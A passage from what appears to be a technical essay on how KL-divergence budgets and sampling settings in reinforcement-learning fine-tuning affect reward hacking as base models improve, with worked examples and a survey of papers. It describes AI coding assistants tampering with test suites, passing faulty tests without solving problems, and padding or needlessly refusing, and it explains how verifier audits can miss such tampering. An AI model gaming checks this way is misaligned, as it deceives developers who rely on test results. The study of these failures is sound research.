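| Raychev and colleagues, direct judge | 0.6B to 8B | coefficient and steps | higher gold rating |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B to 32B | coefficient | higher panel reward, same growth in wrong credits |
| *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* | 2B to 32B | coefficient | less hacking under the simplest reward |
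| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | coefficient, but not the reward model | less deterioration, less reliance on length |

The only direct evidence on a fixed cap is Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made almost no difference. Most support for the optimistic argument comes from experiments with fixed coefficients. A fixed coefficient can let a weaker model move further from its reference, as happened with Rafailov and colleagues' 1B model, so some of the larger models' advantage may come from having stayed closer to their references.

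The clearest support for the opposing argument comes from experiments that fix the amount of training. The 8B story-writer passed its peak early, and in the programming experiments described earlier, the hacking rate rose from 8% at 1.5B parameters to 65% at 14B. Both results could mean that larger models learn exploits in fewer steps, without using fewer nats.

The kind of exploit may also matter. Larger models relied less on needless refusals and padding, which require no skill, but more often wrote programs that passed a faulty test suite without solving the problem, which requires some understanding of the tests. This difference could make exploitation fall across several generations of models and then rise, but no study has compared easy and hard exploits under the same budget.

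### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would train several base models from one family with the same KL cap and reward, then count how often each model exploits the reward.

The exploit rate has to be measured before training as well as after. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested three starting conditions, all of which already included some hacks. In one, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose while the share that were correct fell throughout training. In another, both shares rose throughout. A comparison between policy sizes that ignores the starting point could mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

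Knowing the starting rate also lets researchers separate the effect of stronger search from that of a higher base exploit rate. Under a cap of 5 nats, an exploit that starts at one in ten thousand can reach at most 62%. Suppose a small model and a large model both start at that rate, and training brings the small one to 6% and the large one to 50%. The large model has come much closer to the limit, as the opposing argument predicts. If the large model instead starts at 1%, it can reach 100%, and a higher final rate may reflect pretraining more than search.

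Changing the policy's size usually changes both its good behaviour and its exploits. Researchers could vary the two separately by including base models of equal size pretrained on different text. Hu and colleagues used this method to move the rate of one blatant exploit between 0.01% and 0.09%.

The experiment should use an incomplete test suite with known holes as the reward, and should also include a complete suite that the policies never train on. Some tasks should let honest work earn full marks, and others should let an exploit score higher, because spare nats are mainly dangerous in the second case. Researchers could also test a learned reward model if they train it once, on responses from all the policies, and keep its training data fixed, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the amount of preference data limits how much a larger KL budget can help.

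The cap should apply to the total divergence over a whole response. Raising it slowly during training, as Cohen and colleagues did, would show each base model's true reward and exploit rate at every budget up to the maximum. If the optimistic argument is right, stronger models should reach their peak true reward at fewer nats and produce fewer exploits at any given cap. If the opposing argument is right, stronger models should produce more exploits at the same cap, even when all the models start with the same exploit rate.

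Each model also needs several training runs, because whether a run discovers a rare exploit is partly luck. Training Mahmoud and colleagues' three policies once each took about 4,600 GPU-hours, two thirds of it for the 32B model, so ten runs at each size would take about 46,000 GPU-hours. Gao and colleagues' comparison could not cover models able to manipulate a reward deliberately, and those models may have to be larger still.

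## What should set the budget when the base model changes

A developer who replaces the base model has to choose a budget before anyone has run that experiment. They can keep the cap, keep the coefficient, lower the cap as the required divergence falls, or tie the cap to the accuracy of the reward model.

### Keeping or lowering the old budget

Keeping the cap is the riskiest choice when an exploit outscores honest work. In the coding example where tampering scores 1.5, 22% of the stronger assistant's solutions were genuine with a cap of 5 nats, compared with 97% with a coefficient of 0.25.

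To lower the cap, the developer samples from both base models and estimates how often each behaves well. If that rate, p, rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the required divergence falls by ln 50, or 3.91 nats. Subtracting this from the old cap leaves 1.09 nats, and the stronger assistant produces 88% genuine solutions and 12% tampering. The old cap was already too loose for the weaker assistant, and subtraction leaves some of that excess in the new cap. Scaling the cap in proportion to the required divergence gives 0.75 nats, with 96% genuine solutions and 4% tampering.

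Neither calculation accounts for exploits. If the stronger assistant tampers 5% of the time before training instead of 0.1%, a cap of 1.09 nats allows 51% genuine solutions and 49% tampering. The developer therefore has to measure e as well as p, or find a rule that depends on how often the scorer is wrong.

### Tying the cap to the amount of preference data

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* relates the useful budget to the number of comparisons. Its central result is that the best achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

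√( min{K, log M} ),

where K is the divergence budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons and the logarithm is natural.

The result comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s.

The budget sets one limit on how much a policy can improve on the base model. In the normal model described earlier, a policy within K nats of the base model can raise the average true reward by at most s√(2K), even with perfect information about every response.

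The data also limit how much a policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing distinguishes the remaining responses from average ones. If a share u of responses is relevant to a given prompt, then on average at most 2uM of the compared responses are possible answers to it. Even a policy that always picked the best of them would gain no more than s√(2 ln(1 + 2uM)).

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, so log M is about 9.2. Ignoring constants, raising the budget from 5 to 9.2 nats multiplies the achievable gain by √(9.2/5), or 1.36. Raising it from 9.2 to 20 nats adds nothing. With a million comparisons, the useful budget grows by 4.6 nats to 13.8, and the achievable gain grows by 22%.

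The researchers advise setting K in proportion to log(uM), but this doesn't make 9.2 nats a safe cap, because log(uM) is only 4.6 if 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt (u = 0.01). With u = 1, the theory's upper limit stops rising at 9.9 nats, but the matching construction guarantees growth only up to 4.95 nats, and then only up to an unspecified constant factor. With u = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons are too few for the guarantee to apply at all. Developers have no standard way to measure u, a stylized stand-in for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

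The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they turn into losses. Its construction uses the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. With a real reward model, exceeding the useful budget can lower the true reward as well as use extra nats without benefit, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

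To test the law, the researchers used a 70B reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 and recorded each proxy's peak improvement. For the 0.6B proxy, a curve in √(log M) fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The results clearly favour very slow growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M at this proxy size. Each curve also had two fitted constants, so a good fit doesn't show that the best cap is log M itself.

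All the responses came from one reference policy, so the experiments don't test a change of base model. In the formula, the base model affects the size of the gain through s, which does not appear in the recommended cap. A new base model affects the cap mainly because the old comparisons are of the old model's responses. If only a tenth of them are informative about what the new model writes, log(uM) falls by 2.3 nats. A developer following this rule should tighten the cap until there are enough comparisons of the new model's responses. The rule has no direct equivalent for a fixed test suite, which isn't trained on comparisons.

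### Coverage and the number of samples

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the scorer's error directly as ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's own responses. Its coverage coefficient C is the average, over a better target policy's responses, of how many times more likely each response is under the target than under the reference policy. If the target is the reference policy with its bad responses removed, C is 1/p, where p is the reference policy's probability of giving a good response. That makes C 100 for the weaker coding assistant and 2 for the stronger one.

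When C is at least 16, no method can guarantee that its true reward falls short of the target's by less than a quarter of √(Cε²). If the reward is pass or fail and the scorer's only errors are exploits that pass, ε² equals the base exploit rate e, and Cε² equals e/p. The optimistic argument's third premise, that the exploit rate doesn't grow as fast as the rate of good behaviour, is therefore a claim about e/p, the same quantity that limits performance here.

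For rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n sampling has a shortfall of at most about

C · ln(1/ε)/n + √(nε²),

up to constant factors. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the scorer badly overrates, and best-of-n picks whatever scores highest. A single number controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to errors, so n can be too large as well as too small.

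Best-of-n is close to optimal when no response is much more likely under the target than under the reference. Pass/fail tasks meet this condition because no response has to become more than 1/p times as likely. For these tasks, a suitable n is about (1/p) · ln(1/ε). When the condition isn't met, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, even if the developer chooses the best n.

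Suppose tampering scores slightly higher than a genuine solution and has a base rate of 0.1%. The formula gives about 345 samples for the weaker assistant, which returns a genuine solution 69% of the time and tampering 29% of the time. If the developer keeps n at 345 for the stronger assistant, tampering stays at 29%. Using the 7 samples the formula gives for the stronger assistant lowers tampering to 0.7% and raises genuine solutions to 98.5%. The standard upper bound on divergence falls from 4.85 nats to 1.09.

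Huang, Block and colleagues also propose a pessimistic alternative. It discards responses that score below a threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by its score above the threshold, divided by a coefficient β. The multiplier thus grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. This corresponds to penalizing chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squares of the probability ratios and directly limits how much a policy can amplify the scorer's average error. (Cohen and colleagues apply a similar caution to the reference policy instead of the reward.)

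The pessimistic method's guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples, n, grows. In a test on grade-school maths problems with several reference models, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under the pessimistic method did not show this decline. But the best β is about √(ε²/C), and a developer may not know ε or C. In the coding example, the best β rises from 0.003 to 0.022, so the stronger base model needs a penalty about seven times as strong.

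Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether best-of-n needs replacing. They note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method in the earlier experiments. They measure success by win rate, the probability that a response beats one from the reference policy, instead of average true reward. They measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong response from a pair, instead of by squared error. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do much worse.

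Best-of-n sampling with a large n still leads to exploitation of the scoring function. One remedy is to pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of the samples, which makes the method a quantilizer. Drawing more samples then gives a more accurate estimate of the cutoff without making any response much more likely. The developer still has to choose the fraction.

The table shows how the settings change in the coding example when p rises and tampering stays at 0.1%.

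| Method | Setting at p = 0.01 | Setting at p = 0.5 | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the cap by subtraction | 5 nats | 1.09 nats | p |
| Cap tied to comparisons | about log(uM) | the same, or less if the old comparisons fit the new responses poorly | u |
| Best-of-n | n = 345 | n = 7 | p and ε |
| Pessimistic sampling | β = 0.003 | β = 0.022 | p and ε |
| Random choice from the top fraction | top 1% | top 50% | p |

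Coverage theory supports tightening the budget as the base model improves, if ε stays the same. But ε is an average over the new model's responses. If the new model writes more convincing wrong answers, ε rises even though the scorer hasn't changed, so the developer has to measure it again.

### How a better policy can hide a verifier's faults

Measuring a verifier on a better model's outputs can be misleading. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes a case in which a successful output must meet two requirements, and a separate verifier checks each one. A developer audits one verifier by calculating how often it ranks a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

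In one task, the verifier checked whether a design was feasible. Training raised the share of feasible designs from 26% to 87% and the overall success rate from 2.6% to 9.5%, but the verifier's audit score fell from 0.80 to 0.51. The verifier had not become worse, since verifiers of this kind still scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in direct tests on infeasible designs from trained policies.

The score fell because the mix of failures changed. Let f be the share of failures that already meet the requirement the verifier checks. The audit score is

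(1 − f) × (score against failures of its own requirement) + f × (score against all other failures).

A perfect feasibility verifier scores 1 against infeasible designs. It scores 0.5 against feasible designs that fail for another reason, because it can only tie. If f is the fraction of failed designs that are feasible, the verifier's audit score is 1 − f/2, which approaches 0.5 as infeasible designs disappear.

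The same arithmetic can make a faulty verifier score almost as well as a perfect one. At f = 0.97, a perfect verifier scores 0.515, and one that ranks every infeasible design above every success scores 0.485. For a coding assistant, the equivalent would be a tampering detector audited on a model that rarely tampers. At a base exploit rate of 0.1%, a thousand outputs contain about one example of tampering, too few to show whether the detector works. Training against that detector could then make tampering common.

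Retraining the verifier in response to a low score can weaken it further. When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained verifiers on an improved policy's outputs, labelled only for overall success, the verifiers became worse at catching failures that the policy no longer produced. Keeping examples of those failures in the training data prevented this.

A developer who ties the cap to accuracy should therefore keep a collection of known exploits, including ones from older models, and score the verifier on each kind separately. The developer still needs fresh outputs to find new exploits. Wahi similarly argues that a stopping rule needs evidence of quality that the optimizer cannot influence.

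### Reference resets

All four rules assume that the developer measures divergence from the same reference throughout training. Many training runs instead periodically reset the reference to the current policy, as in *Ring-Zero* (Tang et al.), which returns the measured divergence to zero.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, calculate the effect. If each stage reaches its ideal policy under a KL coefficient β, then after t stages

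π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(t · R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original base model. This is the policy that a single run would reach with a coefficient of β/t.

The stronger coding assistant starts with 0.1% tampering. With a tampering reward of 1.5 and a coefficient of 0.25, 97% of its attempts are genuine solutions and 1.4% are tampering after one stage. After two stages the shares are 90% and 10%, and after four they are 14% and 86%. No stage moves the policy more than 0.62 nats from its latest reference, and the four distances add up to 1.5 nats, but the final policy is 5.6 nats from the original base model. A developer who monitored only the divergence within each stage would see nothing unusual.

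Developers have good reasons to reset the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training, keeps a KL penalty for stability but resets the reference periodically, because it found that the penalty came to dominate the training objective and slowed learning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference so that a model rewarded for shorter reasoning changes gradually and doesn't forget how to reason.

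Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a fixed reference can also make training extremely slow. They construct a case where the base model gives the best response with probability of at least one in six. Ordinary policy gradient training first makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to prevent this. Resetting the reference allows a stronger penalty at each stage and still lets the policy reach the highest reward. Their analysis assumes the reward is correct, but if the highest-scoring responses are exploits, a method that reliably reaches them is more dangerous.

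Resets may also protect against reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference led training to regions where small changes to the model affect the reward less, and where the reward model was more accurate. This improved results on a summarization task. Penalizing steep reward gradients directly, without any KL penalty, worked even better. They do not show that this prevents training from settling on a wide region where the reward model is consistently wrong.

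### How often developers keep a KL term

Training reports from 2025 and 2026 show no common practice. Ackermann and colleagues note that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer. DAPO, a widely used training algorithm, also omits it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because two GPUs could not hold both the policy and a reference model in memory. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its published formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

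Other developers keep the penalty term. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 and a frozen, fine-tuned reference model. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a screen, found that performance was highly sensitive to the coefficient. It strengthens the penalty for high-reward responses, because the ordinary penalty may barely restrain responses that the original model is already likely to produce.

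The coefficient is often tiny. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. With a reward of 1 for passing, the exponential formula would let training multiply the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is no limit in practice. The formula is only a rough guide, because real algorithms rescale rewards and penalties.

In some reports, the KL term limits distance from a policy other than the base model. In its controlled experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from the policy that produced the latest batch of responses. Removing this penalty made the comparison algorithm collapse when rewards were sparse. By contrast, *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found no noticeable difference between training with and without a KL penalty.

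Of these twelve systems, five have no active KL penalty, and only *ReviewGuard* and *GuirlVG* clearly use a fixed reference. This is not a representative sample, but it shows that a developer can report a KL penalty without limiting the total distance from the base model. A developer who trains without a penalty, or who resets the reference, can still measure that distance at checkpoints and stop training when it reaches a cap.

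### The cost of limiting optimization

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting the amount of optimization is worth the loss of performance, which it expects to be significant. It argues that methods such as quantilizers and satisficers (which accept the first option that is good enough) restrict an agent's planning and execution whether or not an exploit is available. It considers limiting how far ahead an agent plans and having overseers approve its steps more promising, although this also reduces performance somewhat. According to the paper, developers haven't tested most methods of limiting optimization in frontier systems.

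The loss of performance also creates a safety problem because it gives developers a reason to loosen the budget. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A developer who keeps turning the knob may therefore get no warning before the failure.

*ARMOR* shows how hard it can be to find a useful setting. Huang, Wu and colleagues resumed training from a maths model's best checkpoint and used that checkpoint as the reference. Coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed a fall in accuracy on a separate set of problems, while a coefficient of 1 prevented the fall but also stopped further improvement. The reward checked for correct answers, so the fall came from poor generalization rather than a faulty proxy.

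*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a theoretical reply to the objection that a budget sacrifices performance. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward without limit does worse than an uninformed policy, unless its designers specify the reward in an astronomical amount of detail. With a strong enough KL penalty, however little information the designers can supply, some proxy exists that lets the agent improve on the starting level of performance. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law". If the model is right, a budget's lost performance should not be measured against a highly capable agent without limits, because that agent's apparent advantage ends in catastrophe.

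The theorem answers only part of the objection. It guarantees some improvement, which may be small, but doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. It also doesn't compare a KL budget with better oversight or shorter planning horizons, which might provide the same protection with fewer drawbacks.

A stronger base model loses less performance to the budget on tasks it already does fairly well, because those tasks require little selection. If only 0.01% of the base model's responses succeed (p = 0.0001), a quantilizer would have to discard the other 99.99%, and a tight budget would not allow that. The budget therefore limits performance most on tasks that the base model can rarely do, where developers have the most to gain from further training.
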